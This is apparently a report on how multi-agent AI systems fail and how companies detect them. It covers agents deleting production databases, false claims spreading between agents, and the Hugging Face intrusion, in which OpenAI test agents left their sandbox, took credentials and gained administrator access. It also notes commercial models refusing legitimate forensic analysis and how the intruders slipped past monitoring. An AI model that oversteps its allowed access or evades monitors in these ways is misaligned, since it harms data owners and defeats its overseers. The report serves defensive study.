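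This kind of delay protects only the volume or database as a whole. If an agent deletes the records inside it, as in Lemkin's case, the database is still there but empty, and the company needs a backup. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a continuous history that lets users restore a production database to any second in the previous seven days. Customers on some plans can extend this to 28 days, but they pay for the extra storage. A restore also removes any changes made after the chosen moment. If an agent corrupts a rental company's records at 10 a.m. and someone notices at 2 p.m., restoring the database to 9:59 erases four hours of genuine bookings.

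Backups also need to be stored where the agent cannot delete them. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deleted its backups, and Crane believed he had lost all his recent data. However, Railway kept separate off-site copies that the agent could not reach.

Railway also offers staged changes, which hold proposed edits until someone presses a button to apply them. In May 2026 a customer wrote, in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database. An automated reply pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so they had never taken effect. Another customer reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the same agent did delete a disk, and Railway did not reply in that thread. Staging slows every routine change and relies on human approval, which works less well when people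 have to give it often.

Some harm cannot be undone. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes but removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The gym could have built a way to restore the customer's place, but only if it had expected the problem. Delay does not help with stolen data, because Cloudflare could not have undone the Drift attackers' access to its support cases.

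### Caps and automatic cut-offs

Spending and rate caps are well suited to limiting harm caused by repeated actions. In one of the incidents with a $47,000 bill in Halamish and Tokarev's collection, an agent made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend. A cap of 100,000 calls a day would have limited it to 200,000 calls and a bill of about $4,100. In another case, a coding agent that kept retrying a failed job spent $4,200 in three hours. A $100 hourly cap would have stopped it after about four minutes. But caps can also block legitimate increases in activity. If a retailer limits its agents to twice their normal activity, they may stop working in the middle of a sale.

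Rate caps don't prevent a single destructive call. The PocketOS agent made one deletion request, so even a limit of one a day would have allowed it. A limit on the size of each action might have helped, like the retailer's £200 ceiling on each refund. For example, a database could refuse any command that removes more than 1% of its records. Someone would have to lift the limit for every legitimate deletion above that size, and an agent could get around it by deleting records in small batches unless the limit also covered the daily total.

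An automatic cut-off stops a system when a measurement passes a set level, without waiting for a person. Knight had one for some of its trading strategies, but not for the router. The SEC also criticised the firm for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. That comparison would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in. To prevent a deletion, a cut-off has to check the request before the system carries it out.

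A false cut-off does more harm than a false alert because it halts real work instead of wasting two minutes of an analyst's time. If the company with 75,000 workflows a day installed a cut-off that was wrong once in every thousand harmless workflows, it would interrupt about 75 legitimate jobs a day. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so stopping it by mistake would have left many customers' orders unfilled. A cut-off is therefore easiest to justify when it is set at a level that normal work never approaches, such as a router sending thousands of times more orders than it received.

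## Experiments on how errors spread from agent to agent

A workflow can also fail without any destructive command, because one agent makes a small mistake and later agents accept it and build on it. Researchers call this a cascade. The simplest estimate of the risk treats every step as a separate chance to fail. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then:

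chance that the whole workflow succeeds = pⁿ

If each of the 40 calls in the retailer's refund were 99% reliable, the refund would succeed about 67% of the time (0.99^40). It would succeed 13% of the time if each call were 95% reliable, and 96% of the time if each were 99.9% reliable.

In real systems, later agents correct some errors and make others worse, and agents built on similar models tend to miss the same things. The formula leaves out these effects because it assumes that every mistake is final and that no step affects another.

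### Repairs and new mistakes

Suppose each step spoils a share h of the workflows that are on track and repairs a share r of those that have gone wrong. Then:

new share on track = old share × (1 − h) + (1 − old share) × r

With no repairs, this is the pⁿ formula, and if h is 1%, 67% of workflows are on track after 40 steps. If each step repairs 5% of the broken workflows, the figure rises to 85%. If each step repairs half of them, the figure is 98%, and adding more steps hardly changes it.

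*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how often agents in three-agent chains corrected earlier mistakes and how often they introduced new ones. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. The 673 questions covered code, logic and school exams. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight combinations.

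As executor, Claude corrected a wrong answer in 10% of cases and made a right answer wrong in only 0.25%. As critic, it corrected 3% and introduced errors in 1.9%, so its new mistakes cancelled more than half of the benefit of its corrections.

The first agent mattered most. On the exam questions, GPT-4o got about 40% of its plans wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini. Yet when GPT-4o planned, Claude executed and Gemini reviewed, the chain got 91% of the questions right. Working alone, Gemini scored 92% on the same questions, so as the reviewer it may have answered them from scratch. An agent in a business workflow often can't do that, because it sees only a summary of the request.

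Agents can fail in many more ways on open-ended tasks. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems that did coding, mathematics and general tasks. The systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time. Six experts read 150 of the traces and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking. A language model then labelled most of the collection. Common failures included repeating steps (15.7%) and not noticing that a task was finished (12.4%). In one trace, log-ins kept failing because an agent never told its supervisor what format a username needed and the supervisor never asked.

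Most of those systems ran on models from the GPT-4 generation, so the failure rates are out of date, but the failure types are still useful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to newer models and found that incorrect checking was the best sign of a failed run. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps were a much weaker sign, appearing in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones.

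### How one false claim takes over a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled a false claim as something like an infection. An agent "adopts" the claim when it repeats it or relies on it. In each round, every colleague who has adopted the claim has a chance β of passing it to an agent that reads their messages. An agent that has adopted it has a chance δ of dropping it. If k colleagues repeat the claim, then:

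chance of newly adopting it = 1 − (1 − β)^k

With β at 0.37, one colleague persuades an agent 37% of the time, but four colleagues together persuade it 84% of the time. The full model tracks s, the probability that each agent has adopted the claim:

sᵢ(next round) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ)]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

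To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and tracked how it spread. The best-fitting values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, which means that agents almost never dropped the codeword. But agents had no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so the fit is better evidence of how messages spread than of how well agents spot errors.

In the main experiment, Xie and colleagues put a plausible falsehood in the first agent's standing instructions, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They ran teams of three or four agents on six popular frameworks.

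| Shape of the team | Frameworks | How the claim spread | Final share of agents that adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: agents work in a fixed order | LangChain, MetaGPT | One agent at a time | 89%, 100% |
| Star: a hub directs the workers | LangGraph, CrewAI | In a jump, once the hub adopted it | 100%, 100% |
| Mesh: everyone reads everything | AutoGen, CAMEL | Within three steps | 100%, 100% |

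Some of these teams included a reviewer, but it didn't stop the claim. The test was hard, though, because models learn to follow their standing instructions and the agents had little reason to doubt a notice about a data source. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final product, but when they planted the same kind of claim as company policy, it got through in at least 85% of runs in every framework except CrewAI.

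How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In the two star-shaped teams, an error that started with the orchestrator at the hub reached every agent, while one that started with a worker produced infection rates of 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The orchestrator is therefore the agent most worth checking, since it can stop a worker's mistake or pass its own to the whole team.

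Xie and colleagues also propose β × ρ > δ as a warning sign that a network will amplify errors. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. It is 4 for five agents who all read each other and 2 for a hub with four workers. But ρ is zero for any one-way chain, so the rule predicts no amplification in the chains, even though the claim reached nearly every agent in them. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a network is safe, and Xie and colleagues call the measure a heuristic.

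Later corrections leave more contaminated work to fix. A correction at step 2 came after an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds for a correction at step 6. By step 6, the plan, the code and the tests may all be consistent with each other and with the original mistake.

### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues then built a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that match and returns those that contradict a confirmed claim to the sender, with the evidence and a request to rewrite. The rest are uncertain. The fastest setting labels them and passes them on, the middle setting investigates those from influential agents, and the strictest investigates them all.

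The results below are averages over three frameworks and three kinds of planted claim. "Self-review" means each agent rereads its own message before sending it. A token is a word or part of a word that a model processes.

| Defence | Runs with an uninfected result | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
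| Fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. On LangGraph, the fastest setting kept only 58% of runs clean when the false claim was presented as company policy. Spotting false claims made almost no difference unless the program could block them. With blocking switched off, 3% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no defence.

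The program checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built for it. A company may have no equivalent for the facts that matter. The retailer's database confirms the order total of £64 but doesn't record that the customer wanted £32 back. The extra minutes would also be hard to accept in a refund that normally takes eight seconds.

### The contact list that never existed

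Errors can also spread without an experimenter planting them. AI Village is a public project in which AI agents pursue long-term goals, each with its own computer and internet access, and share a group chat. In 2025 its agents set out to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file with that name, and created an empty one.

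All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list. They ran for two hours a day, so the search may have taken up to 32 agent-hours. Several people repeatedly told them that the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk.

The list had entered the notes that the agents kept to remember their work between sessions. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes an organiser's message about a similar belief, that the sign-up form had lost some responses. The organiser wrote that one agent had probably hallucinated it "and then you all recorded it to your memory." The same page, which Claude summarised and which warns of inaccuracies, reports that o3 also gave digital fingerprints for files that weren't there.

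Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such beliefs last. During a session, an agent can check a doubtful memory against its log of actions. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as true. The full-refund note in the retailer's customer record could mislead later agents in the same way.

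The invented list wasted time but did little other harm, and 23 people came to the event. In a company, agents could have paid a supplier or e-mailed customers based on similar made-up information.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An obvious precaution is to have one model check another's work, which works best if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When both models are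 wrong, a more accurate checker may therefore be more likely to have made the same mistake as the model it checks.

Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong, and a second model solves the same tasks so that software can flag any disagreement. If the second model is 90% accurate and its errors are independent of the agent's, it gets about one of those ten wrong. With three wrong answers to choose from, it gives the same wrong answer as the agent a third of the time, so about 0.3 errors go unflagged. If the same tasks are hard for both models, the second model might get five of the ten wrong and give the agent's wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Three errors would then go unflagged, nine times as many. The 60% covers only tasks that both models get wrong, so the figure of five is an assumption.

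Adding more checkers helps less than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, while independent judges would almost never all have been wrong on the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, but the best single model was right 91% of the time. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but the vote did not show which one.

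Discussion can make this worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence.

Kim and colleagues also showed that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks the errors it shares with them as correct. A company that uses a model as judge to measure its agents' error rate will probably get a figure that is too low. It can correct for this by having people grade a sample, or by checking the agents' work against something other than a model, such as a bank record.

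### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility means that people in a group are less likely to act because each can leave it to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among agents that all worked toward the same goal.

In the main task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. Staying within budget meant treating at most 14 patients, half the number who had sepsis, while catching 27 of the 28 cases cost at least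 $1,445 per patient.

The experiment compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager split the same job among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

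Across all the models, single coding agents scored 24 points higher than teams in which each agent had its own module. The teams tested the finished program on real data less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to 4 points.

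That is fairly strong evidence for the explanation, but the Claude model that labelled these behaviours from the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. Although it had to support each label with a quotation, the outcome could still have influenced its labels.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. A group chat and various forms of peer review did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider safety. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the project manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The specification seems to have made each agent more cautious, but it didn't make agents test more.

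Results differed on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap. All the models were Anthropic's, so the remedies may not work as well on other developers' models. A company can't infer how its next team of agents will behave from a good test of one agent, or of one team on one task.

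### Agents that compete for a budget or a calendar

Agents can also interfere with each other when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could talk to each other. The figures are for Claude Opus 5.

| What the users share | Measure | One coordinator | One agent each |
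|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running research jobs | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, a shared food order or trip booking, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the team did.

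Larger teams often stalled. As the number of researchers sharing the job budget rose from four to sixteen, the percentage of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or shrank another agent's jobs without asking. Those runs usually scored higher, although the other agent's user might have been unhappy with the interference.

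More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages scored 81%, compared with 70% for teams that could, perhaps because all the agents could read the same patient notes. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases Opus 5 missed, but the agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

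In the shared orders, the problem was usually timing. The user's request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases, this time blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73% of these cases succeeded with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5. Rerunning them without the block succeeded in 46% and 30%, so the block added about 28 and 32 percentage points. Letting only a team leader place the order barely helped, although a leader helped a great deal with the research budget.

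Comparisons with a single agent are important because a failure in a team of agents may have nothing to do with teamwork. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, and recommend removing the connection between the agents to see whether the failure remains.

Another problem is that identical agents tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of a model chose between two options. With the model Sol, giving each copy a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.0 to 7.25, probably because the copies could use the numbers to divide themselves between the options. Copies of another model, Haiku, all chose the same option whatever numbers they received.

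### Overload loops

An overload loop starts when agents respond to a delay by creating more work. Suppose the retailer's payment service slows down. The refund agent stops waiting and reports a failure, so the support agent makes a new plan and sends the task again. The first request is still in the queue, so there are now two. Unless a shared identifier marks the second as a repeat, the customer may also get two refunds.

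Retries multiply when several layers make them. If the support agent tries the task three times, the refund agent tries each payment three times, and its harness sends each request three times, one refund can produce 27 requests. More generally, if each request leads to m further requests on average, and m is below 1, then:

total requests per original request = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

If each request triggers an average of m new requests, one initial request leads to an average total of 2 requests at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9, counting the first. At m = 1 or above, the average total grows without limit. Overload raises m because a busy service fails more often. If each failure leads an agent to send three new requests, m reaches 1 when a third of requests fail.

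There is little data on how often this happens with agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from live systems, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. The repeated steps that Cemri and colleagues reported are a milder version. According to AI Digest's summary, one AI Village agent announced more than 40 times in a row that it would now stop using its computer, until an organiser stepped in.

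A better-documented example comes from conventional software rather than AI agents. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Northern Virginia disrupted many websites and apps. According to Amazon, it began with the programs that maintain the internet address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service. One program wrote plans for where to send traffic, and several copies of another program carried them out.

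One copy fell far behind and was still working through an old plan when a second copy applied a newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that was no longer true by the time it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The second copy then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service. Each copy was working as intended, but together they left the system in a state that neither could repair. Engineers had to fix it by hand, nearly three hours after the trouble began.

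The system that manages AWS's physical servers then entered an overload loop. It had lost contact with many servers and tried to reconnect to them all at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, which added more work to the queue. Engineers recovered by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system. The service that rents out these servers took about 14 hours from the start of the outage to recover fully.

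Agents can fail in the same two ways. The slow program acted on an outdated check, much as Paliskara and colleagues' agents placed orders before reading their messages. Unlike a fixed program, an agent can also invent a new way to retry, so a limit on one type of request may not stop the retries. A limit on the whole workflow's total calls and spending would stop them, but it would also end some jobs that were about to succeed.

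### Structured hand-offs and end-to-end checks

A structured hand-off replaces a free-form message with fixed fields that software can check. Barrak compared ordinary chains of agents with chains that validated each answer and passed it on in a consistent format. The structured chains did better in 17 of 24 comparisons, worse in five and the same in two. The largest gain was 36 points, for three Claude agents on the coding questions, and the largest loss was about two points.

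Structured hand-offs helped most where the ordinary chain did poorly. Those three Claude agents rose from 61% to 98%, but a single Gemini scored 99%. Three Gemini agents with structured hand-offs beat a single Gemini by about one point on the exam questions and by less than one on the logic questions, and did not beat it on the coding questions. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as single models and took much longer. If one good model can do a task, adding agents may be a mistake. A chain makes more sense when the agents need different permissions, as at the retailer.

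The retailer could require the support agent to fill in a form with the damaged item, the amount requested and the customer's exact words. A missing amount would then block the hand-off, so the refund agent would no longer have to guess what "refund this order" meant. But if the support agent misread the complaint and entered the wrong amount, £64, every field would still be valid and the form would pass the error on to the refund agent.

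An end-to-end check compares the result with the original request, rather than with the previous agent's message. At the retailer, it would compare the proposed £64 with the customer's complaint about one £32 kettle. This catches a mistake wherever it arose, even if every agent in the chain has accepted it. Srinivasan and colleagues' results support giving one agent this job and the power to fix the mistakes it finds, since ordinary peer review didn't reliably help.

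The check has to run after the refund agent looks up the charge and before it creates the refund. It needs to be accurate, because every false stop delays a legitimate refund. A simple comparison of two amounts would cause few false stops, but only if the customer had entered an amount. If a model has to work out the amount from the chat, it may misread the complaint in the same way the support agent did.

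## The Hugging Face intrusion: finding an attack among thousands of automated actions

The researchers who ran these experiments knew where each error began and could read every message, but a security team usually has to work out what happened from logs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to sort through a record of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done.

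### What the defenders had to sort through

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The company grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The timeline includes only the actions the company could recover, so the true number may be higher.

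At two minutes per action, reading them all would take 587 hours, or more than seven working days for a team of ten. Reading one entry per cluster would still take the same team two and a half days.

The actions also came from many short-lived sandboxes (temporary computing environments), according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that each new sandbox had a fresh identity and a random name. An analyst who searched the logs for one name would have found only a small part of the attack.

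Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An analyst skimming the logs could easily mistake such a command for real damage.

Hugging Face says it had to separate real damage from "decoy activity", which suggests the agents meant to mislead. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, describes something less deliberate in an article for SANS. The logs were full of the agents' monologues and pieces of code from OpenAI's test. Some of that code looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, and the team couldn't tell it from real rootkits. The team rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies instead of investigating every trace.

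The confirmed damage was much smaller than the rebuilding effort. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

### How the intrusion surfaced

Hugging Face uses a language model for triage, or deciding which security signals deserve attention. The company says it detected the intrusion because several weak signals pointed to the same problem, not because of any single anomaly.

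Correlating alerts from several detectors can reduce false alarms. As a simplified example, suppose a company has 10,000 machines and four detectors, and each detector wrongly flags 2% of healthy machines a day. Together they produce 800 false alarms a day. If the company raises an alert only when at least three detectors flag the same machine on the same day, and their errors are independent, it gets one false alert about every three days.

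This rule can still catch an attack that each detector often misses. If each detector has a 50% chance of flagging a compromised machine, at least three will flag it 31% of the time. An attack on ten machines would therefore set off at least one alert 98% of the time.

In practice, errors often occur together, so there would be more false alerts than this. The signals also need to share something they can be grouped by. If each sandbox lasts a few minutes and sets off one detector, grouping by machine will never put three signals together. Grouping by the stolen credential might, because an attacker can use the same credential from many machines.

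### Alerts that paged nobody

The software detected the attack, but the alerts did not reach the people on call. SANS, drawing on Hugging Face's debrief for security leaders, reports that the alerts were issued over a weekend with the wrong severity. ZenML likewise reports that an AI security agent connected the signals but rated their severity incorrectly.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a different account, in which the signals never came together while the attack was under way. Most of the evidence is against this. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also says that the correlation worked and that staff didn't notice the result, which fits Hugging Face's own disclosure.

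Neither the disclosure nor the summaries by ZenML and noze give the time of the first alert or when a person first examined one, so it is unclear how long detection took. According to noze, the agents had administrator access to several internal groups of servers by 22:43 UTC on Saturday. Their last recorded action came 39.5 hours later, after the security team had cut off network access. If a useful alert fired on Saturday evening, the company lost most of that time, but the delay was much shorter if the first one came late on Sunday.

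In either case, people had far more time than they did at PocketOS. Kaspersky says the agents took 13 hours to gain administrator privileges. An analyst who needed five minutes to respond could have stopped them well before that, but only if alerted.

Kaspersky lists several signals that the company missed or underrated:

- Hugging Face's defences blocked many suspicious requests over several days, but nobody investigated them.
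- Someone outside the company's network used credentials that belonged to an internal machine.
- A single key registered 181 devices without setting off an alert, though noze describes the 181 as devices that the agents could reach.

Whether an alert for blocked requests detects an attack can depend on the time window it uses. The agents took 1,135 actions on Friday 10 July, the quietest full day. Suppose one in ten had produced a blocked request at Hugging Face. That would have been about five an hour, too few to trigger a rule that pages someone after 100 blocked requests in an hour. A limit of 100 a day would have caught them. But harmless errors also add up over a day, so the daily limit needs to be based on the company's normal traffic.

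OpenAI had trouble judging alerts too. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network scanning in its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. Another alert followed on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

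Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This won't help if the software again rates the signal as low severity. ZenML reports that the company now also flags access tokens used from unexpected places. This change is more useful, and this kind of check would have exposed the Drift attackers.

### Rebuilding the timeline

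Hugging Face gave the full action log to analysis agents, language models that could read the records and build tools to search them. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from noise. The company says this took hours instead of days. According to another SANS page, it took about a day instead of three or four. The two descriptions may cover different parts of the investigation.

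The investigators were also lucky to retrieve some of the intruding agents' own logs from an outside server while stopping the intrusion. They matched these logs against Hugging Face's records. A more careful attacker would have deleted the logs, and most companies would then have only their own records, which might not include the failed attempts or the reasons for them.

The agents had scrambled the stolen data, so a plain text search found only a quarter of the passwords and other secrets that investigators eventually identified. The investigators found the rest after a language model helped them recover the scrambling method and key, which the agents had left in the logs. A company that replaced only the secrets from the first search would have left the other three-quarters in use.

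Language models are better suited to reconstructing an attack than to triaging alerts, because people can check the reconstruction. If a model invents an action, an investigator can look for it in the logs, but usually nobody reviews an alert that a model wrongly dismissed.

### Why commercial models refused

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models for the analysis. It had to send them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze and ZenML, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

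The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public, so Hugging Face could run it on its own machines. An outside provider could then no longer refuse the team's requests, and the attack data and stolen credentials stayed inside the company.

But running a model locally doesn't make it trustworthy. SANS reports that Hugging Face had not tested GLM-5.2 for hidden behaviour before relying on it. A model that reads every stolen credential in an investigation needs at least as much scrutiny as the company's other security software.

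Hugging Face and Lee both advise companies to choose and test a fallback model before an incident. SANS suggests that most companies buy access to one instead of owning the hardware, and use software that makes it easy to switch models. This is cheaper, but it gives up part of what Hugging Face gained, because the attack data again goes to an outside company, which may also refuse the work. A small firm could reasonably accept this if it had tested the provider with realistic attack data and agreed how the provider would handle the credentials.

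### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The group connected the model to its own agent software. According to the security company Bricklayer, the agents searched for weaknesses, collected credentials, moved through networks, gathered data and documented the results. People ran the campaign, but the AI made most of the tactical decisions and carried them out.

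Hugging Face's case went further because no person directed the intrusion. Lee's post-mortem calls it the first publicly documented attack that was fully autonomous. As the model's supplier, Anthropic could observe how the attackers used it in the earlier case, while a victim such as Hugging Face sees only the requests that reach its own systems, often under stolen identities.

A model's provider may therefore be able to spot an attack before the victims do. This is only possible if the attackers use a hosted model, since nobody outside can monitor a model that attackers run on their own machines. The provider also has to recognise the activity as an attack. OpenAI was running the agents that entered Hugging Face, but it did not connect them to the intrusion until four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

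### When a company's own agents are just as fast

Speed alone may not distinguish AI attackers from a company's own agents, even though SANS calculates that these attackers gain privileges and move through networks about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. The recorded actions in the Hugging Face intrusion averaged 2.7 a minute, and 5.3 a minute on Saturday 11 July, the busiest day. By comparison, the retailer's agents make 40 calls in eight seconds, or 300 a minute.

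These averages don't show bursts, and one action can involve several requests. Even so, a limit on the number of calls could easily miss such an attack. Adding Saturday's average to the calls from the employee's account in the earlier example would give about 10 calls a minute, still under the account's limit of 14.

Speed is a weaker sign of an attack when harmless work is often fast too. Suppose 90% of attacking sessions run faster than a person could work. If only 0.1% of harmless sessions are that fast, such speed is 900 times as common in attacks. But if the company's own agents produce half of its harmless sessions, and nearly all of the agents' sessions are that fast, such speed is only 1.8 times as common in attacks and does little to distinguish them.

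Speed can still be a useful warning sign on an account that only a person should use. If an accountant's log-in is suddenly used to read five files a second, something other than the accountant is probably using it. This check works only if the company gives its agents separate identities. When agents run under their users' identities, as they do by default in ServiceNow, fast activity under a person's name is normal.

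Elastic, which sells security software, lists other signs of an AI attacker. The attacker may repeat actions that have already worked, follow a skilled step with a badly formed command, or choose a route that no person would. But legitimate agents also make clumsy mistakes, and Cemri and colleagues found that they repeat steps too. These signs suggest that an agent is at work but don't show whether it belongs to an attacker, and Elastic recommends using them only alongside other evidence.

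Looking at what the activity achieves is more useful. Elastic recommends watching for programs that collect credentials, use them in unusual ways or contact unfamiliar destinations, and keeping these alerts on even when an approved agent started the program. But the intruders at Hugging Face sent much of their traffic through ordinary public websites, so a list of known bad addresses would not have caught that traffic.

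Decoys may be the best defense against fast attackers. A company can leave a fake access token where no legitimate task would need it, and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. SANS argues that an agent trying thousands of options is likely to use a decoy that a careful person would avoid. Hugging Face's team said in the debrief that it should have had decoys.

A company's own agents might use the decoys too. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had been a fake, the deletion would have failed and Crane would have received a warning. The warning would have been worth investigating, even though it would not have meant that an attacker was present.

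### Triage by language models

There is a strong case for using language models to sort alerts when analysts would otherwise leave most of them unread. In the earlier example, ten analysts faced 30,000 alerts a day and saw only two or three of the 30 harmful calls. Suppose a language model reads every alert first and passes on 95% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. The analysts then receive about 630 alerts, including 28 of the 30 harmful calls, and three people could read them all. Even if the model dismissed half of the real alerts, the analysts would still receive about 15 of them, instead of two or three.

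Companies already use such systems on a large scale. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), Datadog uses language models to screen about 10,000 proposed code changes a week. When an AI agent submitted malicious changes to the company's public projects, the first alert came within seconds. Elastic ran its own triage tool on a reconstruction of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the tool joined the scattered alerts into one account of the attack. Elastic used synthetic data based on public reports, so this demonstration can't show how often the tool would miss a real attack.

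#### Missed alerts

A model that misclassifies one kind of malicious step will probably do so every time, so alerts about an attacker who repeats that step may never reach a person. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include the number of real alerts its triage dismissed. In the known failure, the alert's severity was set too low, which had the same effect as dismissing the alert.

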